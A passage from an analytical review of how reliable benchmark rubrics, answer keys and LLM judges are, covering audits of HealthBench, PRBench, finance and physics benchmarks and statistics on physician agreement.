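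These reviewers flagged 67 items. About 22 had faults that were already in the original HealthBench criteria, about five had faults from the translation, and about 18 had faults from the model's drafts. No source is stated for the faults in the other 20 or so.

The 1,020 criteria that both reviewers labelled contained 22 faults, or about 2%. The original rubrics probably had more, because the specialists could repair or delete bad criteria before the reviewers saw them. A second count also suggests a higher rate in the originals. Two language models, each run twice, compared the final criteria with the plain translations and classified the reason for each change. All four runs labelled 58 criteria (5.7%) "general improvement", which covers repairs to the source as well as other edits. About 20 of those 58 were medical fixes. Another 104 criteria got that label in only some runs.

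The 79 conversations are also not representative of HealthBench's 5,000. The researchers took only conversations with patients and other lay users, and they favoured ones that seemed to need changes for Japan. GPT-5.5 had rated only 30 of the 300 candidates as usable once translated. Favouring conversations that seemed to need changes clearly inflates the number of country-specific criteria. It is unclear whether it also affects the number of reversed signs or contradictions.

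### The guideline audit of HealthBench Professional

Kaul and Khurshid checked the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional against published guidance. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to separate out the 150 of 1,135 criteria that were not about clinical matters, such as those on formatting, and checked that group by hand. For each of the remaining 985, the same model worked through several steps to find an authoritative document, usually a clinical practice guideline, and decide whether a passage in it supported the criterion. A criterion counted as grounded only if the model could quote a supporting passage word for word.

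| Result | Criteria | Share of 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline has nothing on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline acknowledges a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |

After inspecting the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid presumed that the model had made mistakes on at most 3% of criteria, so they claimed only that 86% are grounded. A 3% error barely affects the large group of grounded criteria, but it matters a lot for the small categories. Three per cent of 985 is about 30 criteria, which is more than the 28 contradictions. If the mistakes were mostly in one direction, the true number of contradictions could be close to zero or about twice as high.

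Kaul and Khurshid used the audit to argue that developers of medical AI rely too much on expert opinion and guidelines and too little on real patients' outcomes, rather than to look for mistakes. They treat the 86% as a sign that physicians writing criteria fall back on official documents and leave out what they know from practice. In large studies they cite, physicians' own adherence to guidelines was about 55% to 60%. Some physicians depart from guidelines because their knowledge is out of date, but some departures may be deliberate. One study found that doctors follow guidelines less closely when the patient is a family member.

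### Why a guideline can't settle whether a criterion is wrong

Guidelines set professional standards for typical patients, and a good decision for a particular patient can go against them. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with published case reports. One concerns an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who often missed her medication. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause leg swelling, furosemide to remove the extra fluid, and potassium to replace what the furosemide was depleting. Her physician recognised the chain of side effects, replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and moved her to fewer daily pills, and she improved.

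OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with citations, gave what it described as a guideline-directed plan, which raised the furosemide dose and added two more drugs. If a rubric for this case rewarded a higher furosemide dose, the model in the audit would probably find a passage to support that criterion. The model might well classify a criterion rewarding the lower dose that helped the patient as a contradiction.

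In another case, the drug ivacaftor resolved a 28-year-old woman's repeated attacks of pancreatitis. The official label lists ivacaftor for cystic fibrosis with particular mutations, and hers was not among them. Kaul and Khurshid gave Gemini the label and a multiple-choice question about the patient, and it confirmed "ineffective" as the right answer. When they added the case report, it switched to "effective, with low certainty". As a check, they invented a second patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol. Given the same case report, Gemini correctly answered that the drug would not help him. They conclude that Gemini's reasoning was sound and that the problem was the label it had to treat as the truth. Their audit has the same weakness, since it also used a Gemini model with official documents as the standard.

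Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that these cases are deliberately borderline, and a single recovery is weak evidence that a treatment works. The cases don't show that most of the 28 contradictions are good medicine. A physician who misremembers a dose also contradicts the guideline, and such mistakes may be more common than justified departures from it. Finding out how many of the 28 are mistakes would require checking each criterion.

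Support from a guideline is also uncertain evidence that a criterion is correct, because the guideline may be out of date. In an example published in 2025, OpenEvidence advised a 37-year-old man to start a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, based on a 2018 American guideline that focuses on LDL cholesterol. The answer did not take into account his result for apolipoprotein B, which many specialists now consider a better measure of risk. A 2021 Canadian guideline gives the two measures equal weight, and an American lipid association issued a statement in favour of apolipoprotein B in 2024. A criterion based on the 2018 guideline could pass the audit, although a physician following the newer guidance would contest it.

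None of the audits measured how often rubric criteria go out of date. Guidelines typically take years to write and committees seldom revise them, so a criterion can follow the current guideline and still lag behind the evidence. Some of the rules that rubrics depend on change much faster. Hisada and colleagues name two that affect their Japanese criteria, which are a 2025 guideline on high blood pressure and a vaccination policy for the 2026 fiscal year. HealthBench dates from May 2025, so rules that changed in the year and a half since then may already have made some of its criteria outdated.

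### Law, finance and professional work

The most direct way to test criteria is to ask other experts whether they are right, as *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) did for law and finance. Its data set has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals with law degrees, finance qualifications or long experience. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for violations of the writing rules. Experts who had not written the task then judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, marking "agree" or "disagree" and giving a short reason. They agreed 93.9% of the time.

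Experts could have rejected the remaining 6.1% of criteria because they were false, badly worded or had little to do with the question, and the published figure does not separate these reasons. Akyürek and colleagues also do not state how many criteria the check covered. It is also easy to agree with a statement that a colleague has already written and edited, so the rubrics may have more problems than the figure suggests.

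Experts could disagree about whether some criteria are wrong, as with one in a PRBench rubric that Akyürek and colleagues print. The user asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without forced asset sales. A criterion worth ten points requires the response to list four steps, the last being "portfolio rotation/asset sales". The expert may have meant a planned sale rather than a forced one. But the criterion gives no partial credit, so a response that lists the other three steps and leaves out asset sales because the user wanted to avoid forced ones loses all ten points.

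Lee and colleagues came across factual errors while testing something else. Their analysts compared 45 pairs of rubrics, with the expert-written ones drawn equally from three finance benchmarks. They report three errors. They had confirmed two against company filings before the review began, and the third, the Tesla error, came to light during it. Two analysts disputed other figures in both the expert and the generated rubrics, but nobody checked those, so three is a minimum. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 45 runs from roughly 1% to 18%.

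An expert who reads a rubric for quality can easily miss a wrong number in it. Two analysts checked figures using a coding assistant that could search the web, one on every question and the other on most, and both identified all three errors. The third analyst worked without the assistant, judged the Shake Shack and Intel rubrics only on their weighting, and preferred the faulty Shake Shack rubric to the generated one.

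### Do experts give the most points to what matters most?

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow their methods from educational testing, where researchers have long studied whether an exam measures what it should. Their list of faults, RIFT, has nine entries: subjective language, ungrounded verification, several requirements packed into one criterion, missing criteria, misalignment with the task, rigidity, redundancy, hackability and miscalibrated weights. It has no separate entry for criteria that are false or out of date.

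One study tested whether measurements of a rubric can reveal which fault it has. It used 60 expert-written rubrics, half from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A language model deliberately damaged the rubrics to produce 720 versions, each with a known fault. Another model then computed 17 measures for each version, such as how relevant the criteria are to the task and how many of them repeat each other. In the main test, which covered eight of the faults, a simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the correct fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

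Aich and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 the task and the rubric and asked it to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as undamaged. The classifier had an advantage, however, because it worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original. Someone auditing a real rubric has no clean original.

Their most striking result concerns weights. They score how essential each criterion is with a formula called the content validity ratio:

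CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts on a panel and nₑ is the number who call the criterion essential. With five experts, four "essential" votes give a ratio of 0.6, and one gives −0.6. Aich and colleagues then rank each rubric's criteria by points and by this ratio, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. In 10 of 48 rubrics, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points.

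A related measure is the highest score a response can get while failing one essential criterion. If a panel considered fluids essential in the haemophilia case, a response that did everything else right would still score 80%, because fluids account for seven of the 35 available points.

However, a language model judged the criteria by playing the experts on the panel. GPT-5.5 wrote five short expert profiles for each task from the task's instructions. For a task on cardiac care in ambulances, these included an interventional cardiologist and a clinical documentation auditor. So a model's view of what matters conflicts with the experts' weights in about a fifth of rubrics. The model may be right in some of them, while in others the expert may have known something about the job that the instructions leave out.

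Any negative correlation counts as "backwards", and a short rubric can have one by chance. If experts assigned points with no regard to what the simulated panel valued, about half of the rubrics would be backwards. Only a fifth were, so the experts and the panel mostly agreed.

### Which of these rates can be compared?

| Audit | Standard of truth | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | Two reviewing physicians, after a specialist's revision | 1,020 criteria from 79 HealthBench conversations, chosen for adaptation to Japan | About 2% flagged for a fault in the original |
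| Kaul and Khurshid | A guideline or similar document, matched by a language model with manual checks | All 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional | 2.8% contradicted, 6.8% not covered, 0.9% in an acknowledged gap |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Agreement of independent experts | PRBench criteria in law and finance, number not given | 6.1% not endorsed |
| Lee and colleagues | Company filings and consistency between figures | 45 expert rubrics from three finance benchmarks | 6.7% of rubrics (3) with a factual error |
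| Aich and colleagues | Five experts simulated by a language model | 48 expert rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench | 21% of rubrics (10) with weights backwards |

The two health audits are the most comparable, since both count individual criteria that physicians wrote for OpenAI. But they mostly count different faults, so their similar rates of about 2% and 2.8% are not evidence of agreement. Checking criteria one at a time against a guideline can't reveal duplicates or conflicts between criteria, and the Japanese reviewers did not look up every criterion in the guidelines. If the two groups of faults hardly overlap, and if HealthBench and HealthBench Professional are similar in quality, the combined rate would be nearer 5%. The PRBench figure of 6.1% is consistent with that estimate, since it covers both groups of faults as well as poor wording, although it comes from other professions.

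Error rates per rubric and per criterion can't be compared directly, because each rubric contains many criteria. If the 45 finance rubrics had 15 criteria each, and the three faulty ones had a single error each, the rate per criterion would be 0.4%. The 28 contradictions in HealthBench Professional can affect at most 5.3% of its 525 tasks. If faults were spread at random, a 2% rate per criterion would leave 23% of the longer rubrics in the Japanese sample, which have about 13 criteria each, with at least one fault. In PRBench, with nearly 18 criteria per task, a 6.1% rate would affect about two thirds of the rubrics. The real shares are probably lower, because faults tend to cluster. For example, the leg-cramp rubric had two duplicates and two criteria with doubtful evidence.

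The result on backwards weights can't be compared with any of the others, because every criterion in a badly weighted rubric may be correct.

The formula for the share of reward differences can be applied to these error rates per criterion, assuming that half of the responses meet each wrong criterion and that the policy meets 95% of the correct ones. Wrong criteria then cause about 10% of the reward differences if 2% of criteria are wrong, and about 25% if 6.1% are. For wrong criteria to cause half of the differences, the policy would have to meet 99.5% of the correct criteria in the first case and 98.3% in the second. These results depend heavily on the assumption that responses split evenly on wrong criteria. None of the 54 responses gave the Brazilian emergency number, so they did not split on it at all, but a model may well advise skipping a dose of sertraline in some samples and not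 in others.

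## How far do physicians agree on rubric judgments, and what does their agreement show?

A physician may think a criterion doesn't belong in a rubric, because it is false or doesn't matter for this patient, or she may accept the criterion but dispute whether a particular response meets it. The audits were about whether criteria belong, but nearly all published figures on physician agreement are about whether responses meet them. Most of those figures also come from HealthBench's consensus criteria, which several physicians had already approved for the conversation. For both reasons, these figures are weak evidence of how many criteria physicians would reject.

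Hisada and colleagues had two physicians read each Japanese criterion and, in the same sitting, judge first whether it needed fixing and then whether one model's response met it. The physicians agreed on whether the criterion needed fixing in 93.7% of cases, but on whether the response met it in only 75.6%.

This makes criteria look like the easy part, but a specialist had already revised them, and when nearly every item gets "no issue", two reviewers will mostly agree whatever they think of the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

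κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two people agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.51 for the verdicts on responses and close to zero for the criteria.

Hisada and colleagues attribute the near-zero value to the lopsided labels and take the 93.7% as a sign that the specialists did good work. Their counts also suggest that the two reviewers agreed that most criteria were fine but hardly agreed on which ones weren't. The reviewers raised 68 objections, and 65 criteria drew at least one, so at most three criteria can have drawn an objection from both reviewers. If each reviewer had objected to the same number of criteria but picked them at random, they would have overlapped on about one.

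A criterion can also be medically valid without being clinically relevant. For *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated model-written criteria without knowing how each was produced. They judged nearly all the criteria medically valid, but rated about 86% of those from a single model as clinically relevant, compared with 99% of those that three models had proposed independently.

Physicians answering on their own also leave out most of what other physicians' rubrics ask for. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians answered 285 Chinese clinical cases, and a separate group of physicians scored the answers against 30 physician-written criteria per case. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30. Some of the gap must come from brevity, since few doctors would write out 30 points for a patient. The benchmark also deliberately excludes cases that models found easy, which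 may lower the score further. Still, the average is much lower than one would guess given that reviewers approve 94% of the criteria they are shown.

### Where do physicians split on HealthBench?

Borgohain and Mariathas made the most detailed study of physicians' verdicts on responses. They analysed the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases in HealthBench. Each case pairs one response to one conversation with one of the 34 consensus criteria, and 94.1% of cases received verdicts from exactly two physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they said "met" 77% of the time, they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

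Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to split the variation in verdicts into three parts: differences between physicians in their tendency to choose "met", differences between criteria in their tendency to be judged "met", and a remainder that neither explains.

| Source | Share of the variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which physician is judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it is | 15.8% |
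| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that physicians differ only modestly in strictness. On the same mix of cases, a fairly strict physician would answer "met" about 69% of the time and a fairly lenient one about 82%. Dropping the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. Because the model has no term for the response, the remainder also includes differences that physicians agree about, such as one response sending the patient to hospital and another failing to. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. If two physicians differ on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So about 60% of the variation in verdicts comes from physicians differing over the same case, and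 the other 40% comes from differences between criteria and between responses that both physicians recognize.

The identity of the criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure. If nearly every response met one criterion and only half met another, and physicians never disagreed about either, knowing the criterion would help predict the verdict but not whether physicians would disagree. In the real data, disagreement is spread fairly evenly across the seven groups of criteria, from 19.2% for expressing uncertainty properly to 30.0% for asking the user for missing context.

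By the simplest measure, differences between criteria account for only 3.9% of the variation in physician disagreement, but they can still matter in practice. Most of the variation in any yes-or-no outcome is between individual cases, so even 3.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points between criteria. It would not be unusual for one criterion to split physicians 30% of the time and another 15%. Still, at least among the 34 consensus criteria, removing a few terrible ones would not eliminate the disagreement.

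Nothing else in the data predicted disagreement well. Disagreement did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A classifier using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing, and one using simple features such as length and wording did only slightly better.

### Is the medicine uncertain, or is information missing?

For 711 of the prompts, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Some prompts lack information that someone could supply, such as the patient's age or what the user is really asking. In others, the only uncertainty is in the medical knowledge itself.

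Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 28.0% of cases with missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas express this as odds ratios relative to cases with no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 with missing information and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 with no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. The ratio for medical uncertainty is 1.01, so it made no detectable difference.

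The physicians were asked whether a response met a criterion, so their agreement does not show that they agree about contested medicine. Two physicians can agree that an answer admits the evidence is weak and then treat the patient differently. They can also agree that a response names low magnesium as a cause of leg cramps, which earns points under a criterion that the Japanese reviewers doubted. Physicians can therefore agree closely on verdicts even when many of the rubric's criteria are contested.

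The effect of missing information is better established and easy to explain, since physicians fill the gap with different assumptions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes this problem in a benchmark that asks models to calculate clinical scores from patient notes. Many notes cover weeks or months, but the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Other answers depend on the date. For example, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention guidance on converting methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine used a tiered rule before 2023, so the number a physician considers correct depends on which version they have in mind.

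Even so, the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. The HealthBench data can't be used to measure this directly because no physician judged the same case twice. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

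### Does disagreement fade as responses improve?

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that disagreement varied with response quality, measured by the average share of "met" verdicts. They fit an inverted U, in which physicians mostly agree about clearly bad and clearly good responses and split over middling ones. The disagreement rate was 38.5% in the lowest quality group, where under half of the verdicts were "met", and 1.9% where more than 94% were.

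Part of this curve is an arithmetic effect, as they acknowledge, because the same verdicts define both quality and disagreement. If two physicians each independently say "met" with probability p, they will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50%, 18% when p is 90% and 2% when p is 99%. Independent random verdicts would therefore also produce an inverted U as p varies. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case's own verdicts out of its quality score, quality still explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%.

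For a strong policy, the absolute amount of disagreement must fall, since there is little left to disagree about when nearly every response meets nearly every criterion. But the other differences between responses shrink too, just as they did in the 20-criterion model. What matters is how much of the remaining variation in verdicts is disagreement:

disagreement's share = D / [2p(1 − p)]

The share of variation in verdicts that comes from physician disagreement is D / (2p(1 − p)), where D is the rate at which two physicians differ and p is the share of "met" verdicts. This is essentially 1 − κ. If a weak policy meets a criterion half the time and physicians differ on 25% of its responses, disagreement makes up 50% of the variation. If a stronger policy meets the criterion 95% of the time, disagreement makes up 74% of the remaining variation when physicians differ on 7% of its responses, and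 32% when they differ on 3%.

HealthBench's results for its best responses don't show how much of the remaining variation in physicians' judgments is disagreement. With a disagreement rate of 1.9%, the share is 48% if physicians said "met" 98% of the time, and 96% if they said it 99% of the time. Disagreement did fall, but this is weak reassurance about the signal that a strong policy trains on. A judge gives only one verdict in each disputed case, and if it keeps siding with the same physicians, the policy can learn their preferences.

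### Do judges agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other?

OpenAI justified using a model as HealthBench's judge by arguing that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. The usual measure is macro-F1, which scores how well one set of verdicts matches another, separately for "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 of those verdicts and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another.

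Borgohain and Mariathas argue that a score of about 0.7 mostly reflects the limit physician disagreement imposes, because no judge can match two physicians who contradict each other. A later experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) compared the majority verdict of five newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, with the physicians' majority on HealthBench cases, leaving out ties. Most cases have only two physicians, so those that remained were mainly ones on which the physicians were unanimous. The macro-F1 was still only 0.681. "Not met" is rare in such cases, which makes a high macro-F1 harder to get, but physician disagreement can't be the cause of the low score.

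Results from Japan look better for the judges. All nine that Hisada and colleagues tested agreed more closely with the final physician labels (0.795 to 0.851) than two individual physicians agreed with each other (0.756). But a review team had settled disputes in those labels, which removes individual physicians' errors from them. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, higher than every judge, though they had an advantage because the labels drew on their own verdicts. On 52 of the conversations that also have English verdicts, the judges scored about 0.67 and the physicians 0.73 with each other.

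A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on the reference used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, so adding judges would not have corrected the leniency.

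A judge and a physician can also reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that both a judge and clinicians had found incomplete. The two fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In an exchange about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician faulted the answer for not warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge faulted it for not warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A policy that learned from the judge would add the judge's warnings instead of the clinician's.

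### How accurate is a judge that agrees with physicians?

None of these comparisons measures accuracy, because the only standard is other people's opinions. Kaul and Khurshid show how much room for error this leaves. They took 5,105 HealthBench cases with the criterion that an answer contains no factually incorrect information, the one a Japanese reviewer thought nobody could judge. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged each case.

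| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians say "met" | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians say "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met (no factual errors) | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Not met | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two clinicians gave the same verdict in 3,847 cases (75.4%). GPT-4.1 agreed with one of them, chosen at random, 78.5% of the time, so it agreed with clinicians at least as often as they agreed with each other.

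If all three are right whenever they agree, they are all right in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. In the other 1,725, at least one must be wrong, but the table doesn't show which. It is consistent with GPT-4.1 being wrong in all of them, which would make it 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88% accurate on average. It is also consistent with GPT-4.1 being right in all of them, which would make it 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5% accurate on average.

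Neither extreme is likely. For GPT-4.1 to be 100% accurate, it would have to be right all 467 times that it contradicted two clinicians who agreed. If we trust the clinicians whenever they agree with each other, its accuracy lies between 66% and 91%, which is still a very wide range. It could even be below 66%, because the model and both clinicians could share a mistake, such as an outdated recommendation they all learned from the same textbooks.

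In the table, clinicians said "met" in 78.8% of their verdicts. A judge that always said "met", without reading the answer, would therefore agree with a random clinician 78.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 does. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, but its raw agreement would not reveal the flaw. In the 451 cases where both clinicians found a factual error, GPT-4.1 passed the answer 246 times (55%).

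Raw agreement becomes a less useful measure of a judge as models improve, because errors become rare and agreement becomes easier to achieve. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a judge reviews 100 clinical notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms. The judge's agreement with clinicians is 90% however many notes are unsafe. If 50 are unsafe, it has caught 90% of them, but if only five are, it has caught none.

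### When is disagreement worth keeping?

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that treating disagreement among physicians as measurement noise is right for some criteria and wrong for others. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a matter of fact, so if two clinicians disagree, one has made a mistake and someone should settle it. Whether a note is complete enough is a judgment on which good clinicians can differ, so the correct answer is the range of their opinions. A judge's ratings should fall within that range, and a report on the judge should show where in the range they fall.

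In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists worked from the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

The majority can also be wrong. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) points out that a wide spread of ratings can mean that only some of the experts noticed a hazard. In that case, averaging the ratings or keeping only what most experts endorse would lose the most valuable judgment. A wide spread can also mean that the prompt was vague or that specialties interpret a criterion differently, and each of these causes needs a different fix.

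Han and Kim tested whether the wording could be repaired without going back to the experts. They had a language model rewrite the clauses on which their five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other substantially more but came no closer to the human experts. The rewriting model had no information about which reading the experts had intended. On HealthBench, the edits didn't raise agreement even among the judges.

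Respect for disagreement can go too far, since one side of a dispute is sometimes wrong. The sertraline rubric from the Japanese adaptation contained one such dispute and another in which both physicians had a point. The points for skipping doses were a mistake, which the team corrected. The rubric also gave five points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and took off nine for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding, but it didn't specify an amount. The revised version says that 200 to 300 mg a day, or two to three cups of coffee, has little effect on breast milk, and it penalises only advice to go beyond a suitable range.

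Adding a missing number does not resolve every contested criterion. Where competent physicians would still differ after hearing each other's reasons, the statement in the criterion may be defensible, and the fault is that its points reward one acceptable answer and not the other. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they split, and check whether a different defensible set of labels would change the conclusion. HealthBench's published verdicts make separate reporting possible for its consensus criteria. The other 85% of its criteria usually reflect only the opinion of the one physician who wrote the rubric.

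## When the strongest models lose points, how often is the answer key wrong?

The rubric audits examined criteria regardless of whether a strong model had ever failed them. A group of physicists instead collected a strong model's answers that a benchmark's grader had marked wrong, and checked whether the model, the answer key or the grader was wrong. The questions each have one right answer and no rubric, but an answer key works like a rubric with a single criterion. A wrong key is therefore a criterion error, and a grader's rejection of a right answer is a judge error.

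In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-graded text-only questions from six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote new questions for CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory), CritPt (research-level challenges) and HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard academic questions). The auditors were professors and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, who checked questions from their own subfields.

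On four of the sets, the auditors reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and one attempt at each of 100 random questions from PRISM-Physics and 100 from UGPhysics. It failed 250 of the 502 questions. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question within their expertise, regardless of the model's answers. They reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt.

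Each case got one label. It was a *benchmark error* if the question or its reference answer was defective, for instance because the question omitted an assumption the answer depends on. It was a *grader error* if the question and reference were sound but the grader rejected a right answer, and a *model error* if the model gave a wrong answer to a sound question.

| Benchmark | Errors found | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
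|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the three sets built from existing problems, the model was at fault in 4 of its 152 failures. With HLE-Physics included, it was at fault in 12 of 250, or 4.8%.

Some of the faulty keys are indisputably wrong. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and the key gives −√2. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either. The question's author had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The correct value is 2 − √2, which GPT-5.6-Sol gave. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but supplies no distance, speed or timing. The key gives 33 nanoseconds, one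 of three options, and the model lost the point for replying that the time couldn't be determined.

Others are closer to a misunderstanding. One UGPhysics question is whether a damped particle can ever return to its equilibrium position faster with weak damping than with critical damping. The key's answer is no. The author probably meant that critical damping is the quickest way to settle without overshooting, which is true. But a weakly damped particle can reach the equilibrium point sooner on its way past it, so the correct answer to the question as written is yes.

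### Wrong keys and bad graders

Of the 148 failures that weren't the model's fault, the auditors blamed the grader for 91 and the question or key for 57. PHYBench's grader measures how much editing would turn one formula into another, so it gave no credit to P/(3√6) when the key had √6P/18, which is equal. A better grader fixes this kind of error. UGPhysics grades with rules and a language-model judge. When Ansari and colleagues replaced that judge with a current model, only three of the 22 failures were grader errors, and 18 were errors in the question or key.

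CritPt is the hardest set to interpret, because neither its official answers nor its verdicts on individual questions are public. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on all 70 challenges. The auditors solved 56 of them independently and graded the model against their own solutions. It scored 82.6% on the original questions and 87.5% after the auditors repaired 19 questions and dropped two. So about 50 points of the increase came before the changes to the questions, and the changes added about five.

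The 14 unaudited challenges can't explain the gap. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had earned all its original points on the 56 audited challenges, it would have scored only about 40% on them. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from the way Artificial Analysis evaluates answers. They may well be right, since two other benchmarks had bad graders, but the official answers are hidden, and wrong keys could produce the same gap. Their runs also gave the model tools, which may have helped. Ansari and colleagues also describe a separate audit in which Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected set.

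CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest measure of how faulty questions and keys affect scores, because experts checked every question and the grader stayed the same. Researchers in the field wrote its 50 questions, and 30 were defective. After experts repaired 29 and dropped only one, GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs that Ansari and colleagues print typically add something a specialist would take for granted. For example, a CritPt question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give values that differ by a factor of four.

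### What this kind of audit misses

On four of the sets, the auditors checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on, so the model kept the point when its wrong answer matched a wrong key. The count of faulty questions is therefore a minimum, and the corrections can raise the model's score but not lower it.

Dropping faulty questions also raises the score by shrinking the denominator. HLE-Physics is the clearest case. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on 116, but its number of right answers went from about 95 to about 91, so the whole increase comes from removing 86 questions. That is legitimate if the 86 are really defective, because a model shouldn't lose points on a question with no right answer. But the two scores come from different sets of questions, and the second set may be easier, since an intricate question gives its author more chances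 to leave something out. Ansari and colleagues reply that in many of the excluded cases the model had solved the problem correctly and only the reference was wrong. On CMT-Benchmark, where the auditors kept and repaired questions, the number of right answers rose from about 30 to about 43.

The procedure favours the model whose failures the auditors checked. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% on HLE-Physics before the audit, and were three points apart after it. If GPT-5.6-Sol happened to be marked correct on a faulty question, the question stayed in the set, and Fable 5 could still lose points on it.

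The labels also depend on judgment. The reviewers of the 250 failures saw the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review before deciding, which could have biased them towards the model. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the grader or the benchmark, and only 22 were about whether the model was wrong. Adding all 22 to the 12 confirmed model errors would raise the total to 34 of 250, or 14% instead of 4.8%. The 4.8% figure is therefore uncertain, but model errors would still be a small minority of the failures.

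These results don't measure what share of reward differences comes from faulty answer keys, because the HLE-Physics and PHYBench cases are questions that the model failed on every attempt. The faulty keys took many points off the model's leaderboard score but would have had no effect in training, because every attempt would have received the same reward. A faulty key would affect training if the model matched it in some attempts and not in others, but the selection rule excludes those questions.

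### What the model still gets wrong

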